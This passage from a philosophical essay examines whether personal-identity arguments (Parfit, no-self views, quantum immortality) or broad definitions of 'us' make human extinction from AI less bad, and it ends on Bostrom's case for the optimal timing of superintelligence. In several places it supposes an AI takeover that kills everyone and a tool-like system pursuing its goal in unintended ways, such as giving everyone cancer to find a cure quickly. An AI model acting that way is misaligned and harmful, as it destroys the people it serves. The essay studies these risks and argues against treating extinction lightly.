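In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit explains the first point with an example. Suppose you know that several trees grow together on a hill, and someone tells you that the hill has a copse. You learn what the trees are called but nothing new about the hill, because the copse just consists in the trees. Parfit's reductionism applies the same idea to people. Once you know all the facts about someone's body, thoughts and experiences, there is no further fact about whether that person still exists. Parfit thought that souls could in principle exist and would supply such a fact, but he saw no good evidence for them.

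To show how strange this is, he imagined surgeons replacing some of your cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is you. Suppose you think that if they replaced every cell, that person would be a mere replica. If there must also be a yes-or-no answer to whether the patient is you in every case in between, then at some point a few extra cells would make the difference between your waking up and your death. No one could find that point, since the patient would always claim to be you. Someone who thinks that even a complete duplicate would be you can consider a second range, in which the new cells also resemble yours less and less, until the patient at the far end is a replica of Greta Garbo.

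Parfit concluded that in the middle of these ranges the question is empty. You could know everything that will happen and still have to decide how to describe it. Parfit (1982) compares a person's survival with a nation's, which depends on continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, all partly matters of degree.

People still exist on Parfit's view, just as nations exist although they are nothing over and above their citizens and territory. He quotes Buddhist texts that say there are no persons, only thoughts, experiences and bodies, but he disagrees with the way they put it. Decker's third premise therefore conflates two claims. Parfit would agree that no separate, unchanging self lasts through a life, but he would say that a person does.

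### The teleporter and the divided brain

Parfit's second, more surprising claim is that identity isn't what matters when we want to survive. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* describes a traveller who steps into a machine that records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. Another machine, on Mars, builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars very quickly, while others think he has died.

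Years later he uses a new scanner that leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and talks by video link to his replica, who expects another forty years. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. The two men are not the same person, since neither feels it when the other is pinched. Most of us would assume that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit denied this and claimed that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

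His main argument for this uses a divided brain. Surgeons have cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Tests on these patients suggest that each half can see and respond to things that the other is unaware of. In one case, a patient held a pipe out of sight in his left hand and tried to write down what it was. After he had written "PI", the half of his brain that had not felt the pipe seems to have guessed and finished the word as "PENCIL". The half that had felt it then crossed this out and drew a pipe.

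Parfit took the division further. Suppose that your two brain halves are equally capable and that surgeons can transplant either into a new body. The argument, which Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, restates against a critic, goes as follows:

1. If surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other, the person who wakes up is you. People have survived with much less than a whole working brain.
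2. If surgeons transplant both halves, two people wake up, each with your memories and character. Your relation to each is intrinsically the same as in the first case.
3. You can't be identical to both. If you were the same person as Lefty and the same person as Righty, Lefty and Righty would be the same person, and they plainly aren't.
4. You have no more reason to be Lefty than Righty, so you are neither.
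5. But your relation to each of them contains everything that mattered when only one half survived. Two successes can't add up to a failure.
6. So what matters in survival is something other than identity.

You could keep the idea of identity by defining it as psychological continuity that doesn't branch, which is how MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarises Parfit's proposal. But then you would survive as Lefty only if the other half of your brain was destroyed, for example because a nurse dropped it in the operating theatre next door. It is hard to believe that anything so important could depend on such an accident.

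Parfit holds that what matters is a relation he calls R. In *What Matters in Survival*, Uzquiano defines R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and Parfit accepted any cause, including a teleporter. Connectedness consists of direct links between mental states, as when you remember yesterday's lunch or carry out a plan you made last week. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of seventy may remember almost nothing of being seven, but she remembers being sixty-nine, at sixty-nine she remembered being sixty-eight, and so on back to childhood. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades with time. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person now and two people later.

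Some philosophers reject one of these steps. David Lewis, whom Parfit answers at length, argued that two people existed all along in the division case and shared their early years, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On that account each of them survives, and identity can matter. Others follow Kant and say that whatever the metaphysics, we can't make decisions without treating ourselves as single agents. A student who trains for ten years as a surgeon has to assume that she will be the one who operates. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) defends Parfit against this reply. These disputes hardly matter for extinction, because neither Lefty nor Righty would exist afterward.

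### When nobody wakes up

If Parfit is right and Decker can cite him, sleep and teleportation are harmless because relation R continues. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), the philosopher David Pearce suggests that we fall asleep without fear because, in some sense, we believe we will be reincarnated in the morning. If that belief is why we don't fear sleep, we have no such reassurance about an event after which nobody will ever wake up.

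| Case | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | Experience, for a few hours | The same brain, with its memories and plans |
| Decker's overnight death | One life, until morning | Someone with the same memories |
| The teleporter | One body and brain | A replica with the same memories, plans and affections |
| One person's death | That person's experiences, memories and plans | Other people who remember them and can finish their work |
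| Extinction | Everyone's experiences, memories and plans | No human being |

The argument from sleep compares extinction with the cases in the first three rows, where somebody continues in the relevant sense. A person who dies an ordinary death does not continue in that sense, but other people usually remain, and extinction removes them too. A physicist about to prove a theorem may find some comfort in thinking that her students will complete the proof if she dies, but she loses that comfort if they die on the same day.

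The fourth premise also excuses ordinary murder. A man who poisoned a healthy woman in her sleep could argue that she had already stopped existing when she fell asleep, and that a different woman would have got up in the morning, so he had only prevented a stranger from coming into existence, as contraception does. A reductionist can reject this defence. The poisoner prevented anyone from waking up with the woman's memories and going on with her life, and Parfit thinks that this continuity is what we should care about. An AI system that killed everyone would do the same to each of its victims.

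Decker could accept the consequence and say that our ideas about murder are confused. Some people do draw radical conclusions from the no-self view. Pearce describes the execution of an American for a murder committed twenty years earlier as scapegoating, because the state punished the murderer's "namesake". But people who reason this way about punishment usually want to make us kinder, so it would be odd to use the same premise to excuse killing.

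A weaker version of the argument does survive. If connectedness fades over time, a person today may have less reason to care about what happens to her in forty years than about next week, and so loses less when she dies than a simple count of years would suggest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each successive year matters 2% less to her present self than the one before. Forty more years then count for

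1 + 0.98 + 0.98<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.98<sup>39</sup> ≈ 27.7 years.

Her loss shrinks by almost a third. But the same discount shrinks the very long life that Decker hopes AI will provide by far more, so that a thousand extra years count for only about 50. A person who cared only about years of life would accept up to a 96% risk of immediate death to swap forty years for a thousand if she didn't apply the discount, but only up to about 45% if she did. So someone who takes fading connectedness seriously has a reason to be more cautious about Decker's gamble.

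Fading connectedness also reduces the loss of the near future less than the loss of later years. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, observes that a reductionist might care little about missing experiences five years away and still dread dying today, because he would miss tomorrow and next week. People who expect AI to kill everyone soon fear that kind of loss.

### Why Parfit still feared extinction

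Parfit defended reductionism in the same 1984 book in which he judged the loss of the last 1% of humanity to be much worse than the loss of the first 99%, so he evidently did not think reductionism made death trivial. He thought it should change whom we care about. In a passage Wilkinson quotes, Parfit says that while he believed identity mattered, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he stopped believing it, the walls disappeared and other people felt closer. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others.

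This fits well with a fear of extinction. By the previous section's estimate, sudden extinction would take about 320 billion years of life from today's population. Reductionism may change how we divide those years. If each of us is really a series of short-lived selves, the years belong to many more than eight billion selves, but the total number of years is the same. A person who cares less about whose life it is has only its amount and quality left to care about, and extinction reduces the amount to zero.

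Parfit's consolation about his own death also depends on other people surviving him. He redescribed his death as the fact that, after a certain time, none of the experiences that occur will have certain connections to his present ones. When he described it this way, he wrote, "my death seems to disappear". This assumes that experiences will continue after his death, some with looser connections to him because people will remember him or act on his advice. Redescribing extinction in the same way, as the fact that after a certain time no human being will experience anything, makes it no less bleak.

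Someone might argue that a human death only rearranges some atoms. Wilkinson reports that the philosopher Mark Johnston used this reasoning against Parfit. If identity doesn't matter because it consists in physical and psychological connections, then those connections shouldn't matter either, since they consist in the behaviour of particles, and particles don't matter in themselves. Nothing would then matter. Johnston took this as a sign that something can be worth more than what it consists in, so personal identity might matter after all. Parfit replied that when we talk about identity, we are only describing the connections in other words, whereas the link between a pain and the particles in a brain isn't a matter of words. He could therefore say that pain matters even though particles don't. On either answer, the absence of a separate self doesn't imply that nothing is lost when someone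 dies.

But reductionism doesn't force anyone to share Parfit's view of extinction. He thought it should make us give less weight to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain can't simply cancel another's loss. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) disputes that step. If Steuwer is right, a reductionist can still treat people as separate, each with their own objection to being killed. Such a reductionist would condemn the killing of eight billion people but might not also regret the absence of later generations. Parfit needed a different argument, about who gets born, to show that this absence matters.

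### Different people and no people

Decker consulted only people now alive, partly because any change in the moment of conception yields a different person. The people who would live in a world without advanced AI wouldn't exist in a world even slightly different from it. To ask future people whether they accept the gamble on AI, we would have to consult "all the myriads who could have been", which he regards as utilitarianism under another name.

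Parfit called the difficulty behind this the non-identity problem. Imagine that a country decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two hundred years and much worse for centuries after that. But the policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and after a few hundred years nobody is alive who would have existed if the country had conserved its resources. The later citizens are poor, but their lives are worth living, and without the policy they would never have existed. So the policy is worse for nobody, although nearly everyone thinks something is wrong with it.

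Parfit responded that identity matters less here than we assume. He argued that if the same number of people will live in either of two futures, the one where people are worse off is worse, even if entirely different people live in each. The country can therefore compare its two futures without knowing who would live in them.

Decker is right that a change in AI policy would replace one set of future people with another, but extinction would leave no future people. Suppose a headteacher moves the school's admission date, so that a different group of children starts in September. No particular child had a right to a place, and the school carries on. But she couldn't defend closing the school by saying that the intake had always depended on the choice of date.

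The school comparison shows that these are different choices, though it doesn't prove that an empty world would be bad. Parfit's rule applies only when both outcomes have the same number of people, and someone with a person-affecting view can still hold that nobody is worse off for never having existed. But Decker's point about conception doesn't strengthen that view. It means that we can't poll future people, which is no reason to think their lives would have no value.

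Decker's two uses of identity are also in tension. He suggests that it wouldn't matter if a different individual woke up from sleep with his memories, but in discussing conception he treats the exact identity of future people as so important that a moment's delay is enough to remove them from consideration. Decker could reply that he discounts future people because they have no preferences yet, not because we can't say who they will be, but then he wouldn't need the argument about conception.

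### One moment or one subject

Decker and Karnofsky both entertain a more extreme view than Parfit's. Qualia Computing's *Ontological Qualia*, an essay by the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson, borrows three labels from the philosopher Daniel Kolak. Closed individualism is the common-sense view that each of us is one subject who starts to exist at some point and continues from moment to moment. Empty individualism holds that each of us exists only for a single moment. Open individualism holds that every conscious being is the same subject. Gómez Emilsson counts Parfit among the empty individualists, which is misleading because Parfit believed that persons exist and last in the ordinary way.

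If empty individualism is true, extinction takes nothing from you, because you won't exist in a second's time whatever happens. For the same reason, you gain nothing from a cure for ageing or any other future benefit. Self-interest therefore gives you no reason to take or refuse the gamble on AI, and the only question left is which later moments it would be good to have. If good moments are worth having, that counts against extinction, which would prevent an enormous number of them. Only someone who thought that most moments were bad, or that only suffering counted, would have a reason to welcome extinction.

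Open individualism makes ordinary death much less frightening, since the subject who dies also lives on in everyone else. That subject would survive human extinction as long as other conscious beings, such as animals, remained. But every victim of an AI catastrophe would be you, so even a complete egoist would have to count all 320 billion lost years as a personal loss. If no conscious being survived anywhere, the subject would die, which on this view is the only real death possible. Gómez Emilsson adds the unwelcome consequence that we are also the pigs in factory farms. An open individualist who thought such suffering outweighed everything good might prefer all experience to end.

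It is hard to choose between these views from experience. Gómez Emilsson points out in the podcast that the feeling of continuing from one second to the next fits all three, because a single moment could contain the illusion of a past. His own history suggests that the views don't reliably bring comfort either. A mystical experience at sixteen made him an open individualist and greatly reduced a fear of death that had tormented him since childhood. Years later he briefly became certain of empty individualism, along with several other bleak doctrines, and felt trapped in space and time for ever. He describes this as one of the worst experiences of his life.

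Another argument for reassurance comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Quantum immortality is the idea that you should expect to find yourself in a branch where you survived, because you can never experience one in which you are dead. Alexey Turchin and James Miller apply this idea to AI, which would mean you should expect to survive even if AI kills everyone in nearly all branches. The main objection is that a surviving branch doesn't make up for the others. If AI destroys humanity in 99.9% of branches, weighted by their probability, then 99.9% of your possible future is gone, and so is nearly everyone else's. Anyone who ignored this loss should be happy to play Russian roulette for money. Physicists and philosophers also disagree about whether the branches are real and what their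 weights mean. *My attitude towards death*, which otherwise doubts the common-sense view of the self, acknowledges confusion about why we should expect to find ourselves in the more heavily weighted branches, and recommends caution until someone understands this better.

### Whether denying the self reduces the fear of death

Parfit reported that his death seemed less bad to him after he changed his mind about identity. Wilkinson says this could mean either that reductionism gives us reason to care less about death or that it in fact makes us care less. The second claim is empirical, and Buddhists have made a similar one for many centuries. They teach that fear of death rests on the illusion of a lasting self, so people who see through the illusion should lose the fear and become more generous.

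Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing groups with different beliefs. They gave questionnaires to Tibetan monks and nuns from monasteries in two parts of India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

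In a first group of surveys, about 520 people rated how connected they were to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated their belief in an unchanging core self and ticked the thoughts that helped them cope with death, one of which was that no self stays the same anyway. Nearly 1,600 people then completed a scale on what frightened them about dying in a year's time, which included four items on the destruction of the self.

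The last task measured generosity. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could take it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, and the extra life the stranger would gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Use "no self" to cope with death | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Never give up the medicine |
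|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not tested |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not tested |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31% |
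| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, and nearly all of them said this comforted them. Yet they were also by far the most afraid of losing the self. On the full fear-of-death scale, which also covers fears such as leaving one's family, they scored about the same as most of the other groups. Almost three-quarters would have kept six months of life for themselves even if a stranger could have gained more than five years instead. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that the monastics would be less afraid of losing the self and more willing to give up the six months.

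The results count against the idea that the no-self argument will calm people about extinction, but they don't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also rejected a core self much more than Hindus and Americans did, yet their fear of losing it was no different from that of Hindus and Americans. Only the monastics were more afraid, and they differ from the other groups in many other ways. Wilkinson suggests that regular meditation on dying might keep death on their minds. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhist practice, finds that its subjects fear death because they understand it intimately. The medicine task records only what people say they would do, and the monastics may have thought that their lives would do more good than a stranger's.

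The monastics are also an imperfect test of Decker's view, because they don't think death is the end. *On the effectiveness of Buddhist view of life and death* explains that Buddhism rejects that belief as a kind of nihilism and teaches that the effects of one life carry over into the next. In the survey, the monastics believed in an afterlife no less than the other religious groups. An atheist who denied the self might react differently.

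Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believe the no-self doctrine without feeling it to be true. When you remember your first kiss, it seems to have happened to you, whatever you believe about the self. Buddhist philosophers recognise this problem and distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an instinctive one that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show whether people who had practised for decades would be less afraid.

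## Whether AI systems could count as "us"

Decker tried to make extinction less alarming by doubting that any individual lasts. Another argument questions who "we" are:

1. We go extinct only if none of us is left.
2. Some future AI systems could be among "us".
3. So AI systems of that kind could outlast every member of *Homo sapiens* without our going extinct.

The conclusion follows from the premises. How comforting it is depends on what "us" means in the second premise, and on whether that is what people want to save.

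### Wide and narrow definitions

In ordinary usage, humanity is all the human beings there are. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares extinction in this sense to the dodo's, which happened when the last bird died. Several of the best-known writers on extinction use a wider definition. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord says that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the word should include them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", even if they aren't biological.

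A sensible reason to define "us" broadly is that species change, and in a million years our descendants may belong to a different one. Greaves doesn't think that alone is cause for concern, and Bostrom doubts that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. But a definition broad enough to include our distant descendants may also include machines.

The three definitions include different AI systems. Imagine one that feels nothing, ignores moral reasons and covers the planet with bridges. Bostrom's definition seems to include it, if a machine can count as "life", because it is intelligent and comes from Earth. Its takeover would then not be extinction, though Bostrom could still call it an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition excludes the system because it isn't a moral agent. Greaves and MacAskill's also excludes it, unless something without feelings can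 matter as much as a person. An AI system that felt joy and pain but couldn't grasp a moral reason would meet their definition but not Ord's.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Suppose Ana and Carla, an engineer, both sign a petition to prevent human extinction. Ana wants there to be people like her grandchildren. Carla has Greaves and MacAskill's definition in mind, and spends her career building digital beings to take over from us. If Carla succeeds, she will think they both got what they wanted, but Ana will think Carla has caused the extinction they petitioned to prevent. The one-sentence statement of 2023 allows the same misunderstanding, since it mentions the risk of extinction from AI without specifying whose extinction it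 means.

### Sauchelli's test

Sauchelli starts from what each of us is, rather than from what makes humans valuable. He assumes that "we", "us" and "humanity" refer to the same beings. He then looks for a definition wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems.

If you are a human organism, as animalists believe, you persist as long as enough of your internal organisation continues. Animalists disagree about whether the organism stops existing at death or continues for a time as a corpse. If it continues, a planet covered in fresh corpses would still contain us, so merely continuing to exist can't be what anyone hopes to protect.

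Supporters of the psychological approach, who think you are a mind, point out that machines can keep a body alive after its mind has gone for good. On their view, the organism then outlives the person.

Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They still read our books, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Few people would call this our extinction. He therefore defines a property, H, which a being has if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. An organism can be properly related to us through ancestry or through its ability to appreciate and continue our culture. Only biological organisms can have H, so a digital AI system lacks it however well it knows our culture.

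An animalist can say that each of us is essentially an organism with H. Sauchelli calls this H-animalism and leaves its plausibility open, because "a member of this species or of any suitably related one" looks more like a list than a description of anybody's nature. The view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose people can survive a poisoned environment only by gradually replacing everything except their brains and nervous systems with artificial parts. They keep their memories and might later return to biological bodies. An H-animalist has to call this extinction, because the change disrupts each organism too much for it to persist. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

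On the psychological approach, H is something you have now but might be able to lose and still exist, as you could lose your hair. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome our biological limits through technology, often believe they could live on inside a computer. Those who do can't consistently define extinction as the disappearance of everything with H. They could keep a version of H only if minds like ours need living nervous tissue. Sauchelli allows for this possibility by adding having a suitable biological nervous system to the definition. The tissue would then matter only because minds happen to need it.

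Other supporters of the psychological approach are functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Pain, for example, might be whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature try to escape. If functionalism is right, a computer could have a mind like ours.

| What we are | Evolved descendants | People with only their nervous systems left | Uploaded minds | Digital AI systems |
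|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms of the species *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No | No |
| Organisms with H | Yes, if properly related to us | No | No | No |
| Minds that need living nervous tissue | Yes, if their minds are like ours | Yes | No | No |
| Minds that any suitable system could have | Yes, if their minds are like ours | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have the mental life that makes us what we are |

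*Who would count as "us" on each view that Sauchelli discusses.*

A digital AI system counts as one of us only in the bottom row. This assumes that we are minds and not animals, that minds don't depend on biology, and that the particular system has the right kind of mental life. A superintelligent system might lack that mental life, because "superintelligent" only describes how well a system achieves its goals. An AI system that engineers grew from living tissue might also qualify under the third row, but few people who fear a takeover have such a system in mind.

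Sauchelli thinks that even in the bottom row, it matters why the AI systems are alone. They might have tried and failed to save us from an environmental disaster, or a pandemic might have killed everyone through no fault of theirs. They might also have killed us, and counting as "us" would not excuse that. If the people of one small island murdered everyone else and then flourished, humanity would have survived on all three wide definitions, but the murders would still be the worst crime ever committed.

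### The doubt about consciousness

Sauchelli doesn't choose between the theories, but he doubts that AI systems, at least of the current sort, could be some of us, because he isn't yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital or other non-biological systems to have the kind of consciousness that characterises us. Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to taste coffee or feel cold.

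He states this doubt without arguing for it, so its weight depends on what others have argued. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to biology. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a commentary, describes Seth's article as probably the most developed case for such a view. Before reading the article, the commentator thought biological naturalism was important but poorly motivated. Seth doesn't rule out conscious AI, but he expects that any conscious system would differ from today's dominant designs and be alive in some relevant sense. Whether AI could be conscious has not been established.

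Talking to an AI system may not show whether it feels anything. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, describe a test by Schneider and Turner that examines how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, and whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self. Lavazza and Vilaça believe advanced language models could easily pass unless developers restricted their training. A pass would be hard to interpret because human writing often discusses ghosts, souls and rebirth, and a model that had learned from it could discuss them fluently whether or not it felt anything.

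AI systems could deserve moral consideration even if they don't count as "us". Sauchelli compares them to animals, which deserve it without being part of humanity.

### Surviving, belonging and inheriting

People who say that we could live on as AI may mean any of three things. The first is that a particular person could survive without a biological brain. In uploading, a computer takes over the processes that ran in the person's brain. In gradual replacement, surgeons swap the neurons for silicon chips one at a time. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that gradual replacement is logically possible but think the technical obstacles may be insurmountable. Uploading also raises the problem that two computers could run the same mind, as in Parfit's case of the divided brain.

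Belonging to our kind is different from surviving as a particular person. A newborn baby belongs to humanity without being someone who died earlier, and a newly built AI system could in principle join us in the same way. Sauchelli's question of whether an AI could be one of us is about belonging. He separates what kind of thing we are from what keeps a particular person in existence.

Inheritance is the easiest of the three to accept. An AI system that learns from human writing picks up our jokes, arguments and bad habits. A library preserves much of this too, though nobody thinks the writers survive in it. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça make clear that they have inheritance in mind. They would teach an AI system to behave in ways typical of human beings and give it as much knowledge as possible. They don't propose to upload the contents of anyone's mind,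 which they consider difficult to achieve.

Any one of these could happen without the others. A woman might successfully upload herself in a world where every other AI system was alien to us. An AI system might absorb all of human literature yet have no experiences and belong to no kind that includes us. Even if AI learned everything from us, it wouldn't follow that it is one of us. And if it were one of us, it still wouldn't follow that we live on in it, since a new member of a family is not the same person as any of the relatives who died.

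### One AI system left

Suppose developers build a conscious AI system called Vera from the diaries, letters and recordings of thousands of people. Vera seems to remember a childhood by the sea, a first job and its mother's funeral. Then a virus kills all human beings, and Vera continues to exist for a thousand years.

No human being has survived. An animalist will say so because no human organism is left. On the psychological approach, somebody's memories and plans would have to continue in Vera, but the childhood came from one person's diary and the funeral from another's. Vera has traces of thousands of people, but far too little of any one of them for that person to have survived.

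Humanity may have survived, if the term is defined broadly enough. Vera could meet Ord's definition, Greaves and MacAskill's, and the one in the bottom row of the table. But classifying Vera as human doesn't change the number of dead. The six-year-old girl who would have lived to eighty has still lost those decades, and so has everyone else in her class. An equivalence theorist's estimate of the harm therefore stays the same. A further-loss theorist might think that Vera preserves some of what would otherwise have disappeared, depending on how good Vera's future is.

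The case also exposes a weakness in Sauchelli's reason for caring about humanity's survival, which is that it is partly our own survival. He takes "us" to mean just me and each of you, and he calls the concern a form of self-interest. Vera's thousand years don't serve that interest, because none of the people who had it is there to enjoy them.

Now suppose the developers had modelled Vera on one woman, Marta. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that an artificial successor to an individual could receive her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits inferred from her history. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival, whatever causes it, might say that Marta survives, though even a long diary would omit most of her life. Even if she does survive, the rest of the eight billion people have died.

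The death toll would be zero only if everybody uploaded before the virus arrived and the psychological approach were true. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls this kind of extinction "benign", because the species disappears but its members survive in a new form, and contrasts it with the standard "malignant" kind. Anyone who hopes to outlive *Homo sapiens* needs the extinction to be benign, and it wouldn't be if an AI takeover left only newly built systems.

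### Whether humanity needs human bodies

If Vera doesn't seem to be what we wanted to save, one remedy is to include human bodies in the definition. Finneron-Burns does this, but she first argues that bodies aren't enough. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In a second case, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so language, art and science disappear. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases, even though *Homo sapiens* still exists.

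Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She includes bodies because she doesn't accept that machines could continue humanity with no people at all. If humanity consisted only in what people can do and enjoy, conscious machines that made discoveries, wrote music and flourished could do so. On her definition, replacement by AI would be extinction, no matter how accomplished the AI systems were. She concludes that a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction.

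She explains why bodies matter using Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. From the point of view of the universe, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it can still matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive. He wants a strong enough reason why such kinship *should* matter to us before we let it guide serious choices, such as which policies to adopt.

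His demand is reasonable up to a point, since people have also felt kinship with their own race and used it to justify terrible policies. But a father may put his daughter first without proving that she is better than other children. Partiality towards humans could similarly justify wanting our species to continue. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a world full of happy, conscious machines would be no better than an empty one, just as the father's love doesn't make other children's lives worthless.

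Including flourishing in the definition also implies that humanity would be extinct if a world government made everyone miserable, even with billions of people alive. If those people overthrew the government and recovered, humanity would come back from extinction. It is clearer to call such a regime an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, and to keep "extinction" for the death of the last human being.

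### An heir in reserve

Inheritance looks more attractive when everyone is going to die whatever we do. Lavazza and Vilaça consider a slow disaster that humanity can't stop, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They propose preparing humanoid robots to carry on some of what is valuable about us. Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl wants a robot to learn to be her daughter. The robots would study particular people and copy their voices, knowledge, affections and tastes. There probably couldn't be billions of them, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça would give an algorithm a large part in that decision.

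They accept that such robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and that only part of the value of the human world would then survive. The robots might still treat one another well, and might restart biological life or speed up its evolution until beings like us appeared again.

Erler objects that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. His objection is especially strong if the threat is AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to defeat a rogue superintelligence. But such a network could presumably also stop the superintelligence from killing us, so we wouldn't need successors. A weaker network would survive only if the superintelligence left it alone, but the superintelligence would have a use for the network's computers.

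Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence could itself be a "super-successor", since humans made and educated it and it would contain much of what we have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad. Erler thinks this is unlikely to be any comfort. In the usual scenarios, people design the system as a tool, and it pursues a goal in a way they never intended, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. We have little reason to expect such a tool to have the qualities we would want in an heir.

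He also questions what unconscious heirs would be worth. He grants that a person might survive as an unconscious system if memories and beliefs need only play the right role and don't have to feel like anything, though he finds the assumptions behind this unpersuasive. But he asks how many of us would want decades of extra life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote an ambitious novel, when nobody would consciously read it. For the same reason, he sees little value in a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that took their fields to greater heights with no one conscious to notice. He thinks conscious successors would be a much better reason to adopt the plan.

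Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that they too would rather prevent extinction, and that people can work on prevention while also planning for successors, as a householder can fit a smoke alarm and buy insurance. This answers the charge that they give up too quickly, though money for research on successors may still come out of the budget for prevention. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional brain models grown from human cells. Such a hybrid would contain living nervous tissue, so it might be conscious even if Sauchelli is right to doubt that a purely digital system could be. It would still be a new individual, and building it would not save anyone from the disaster.

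## The gamble on longer lives for people now alive

Unlike an artificial heir, a superintelligence that did what people wanted might save many people alive today, by curing their diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how large a risk of extinction they should accept for that chance. He and Decker both start from the fact that everyone is going to die. Decker concludes that extinction is less terrible than it seems, but Bostrom's argument doesn't need that conclusion. He treats death as a serious loss, so he thinks a technology that might postpone it could justify a serious risk.

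### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. He points out that people who play Russian roulette were safe until they picked up the gun, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Without the operation, the patient can expect several more months, with a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthier years. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how he feels about risk and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

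The comparison with heart surgery usefully shows that banning superintelligence could also lead to deaths. But it makes the gamble look better than it is, because the average person alive has about forty years left, not a few months, and so has much more to lose than the patient. Surgeons also know from earlier patients how often the operation kills, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence before. And heart patients live or die separately. If a thousand of them each accept a 10% risk, about a hundred die, whereas a 10% risk of extinction is a 10% chance that everyone dies and nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

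Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of people who already exist, which explains why it differs so much in emphasis from *Astronomical Waste*. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". When he posted the paper online, he added that readers shouldn't fixate on the specific numbers, and that the planned analysis from an impersonal perspective might never get done.

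### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. He considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many fatal accidents.

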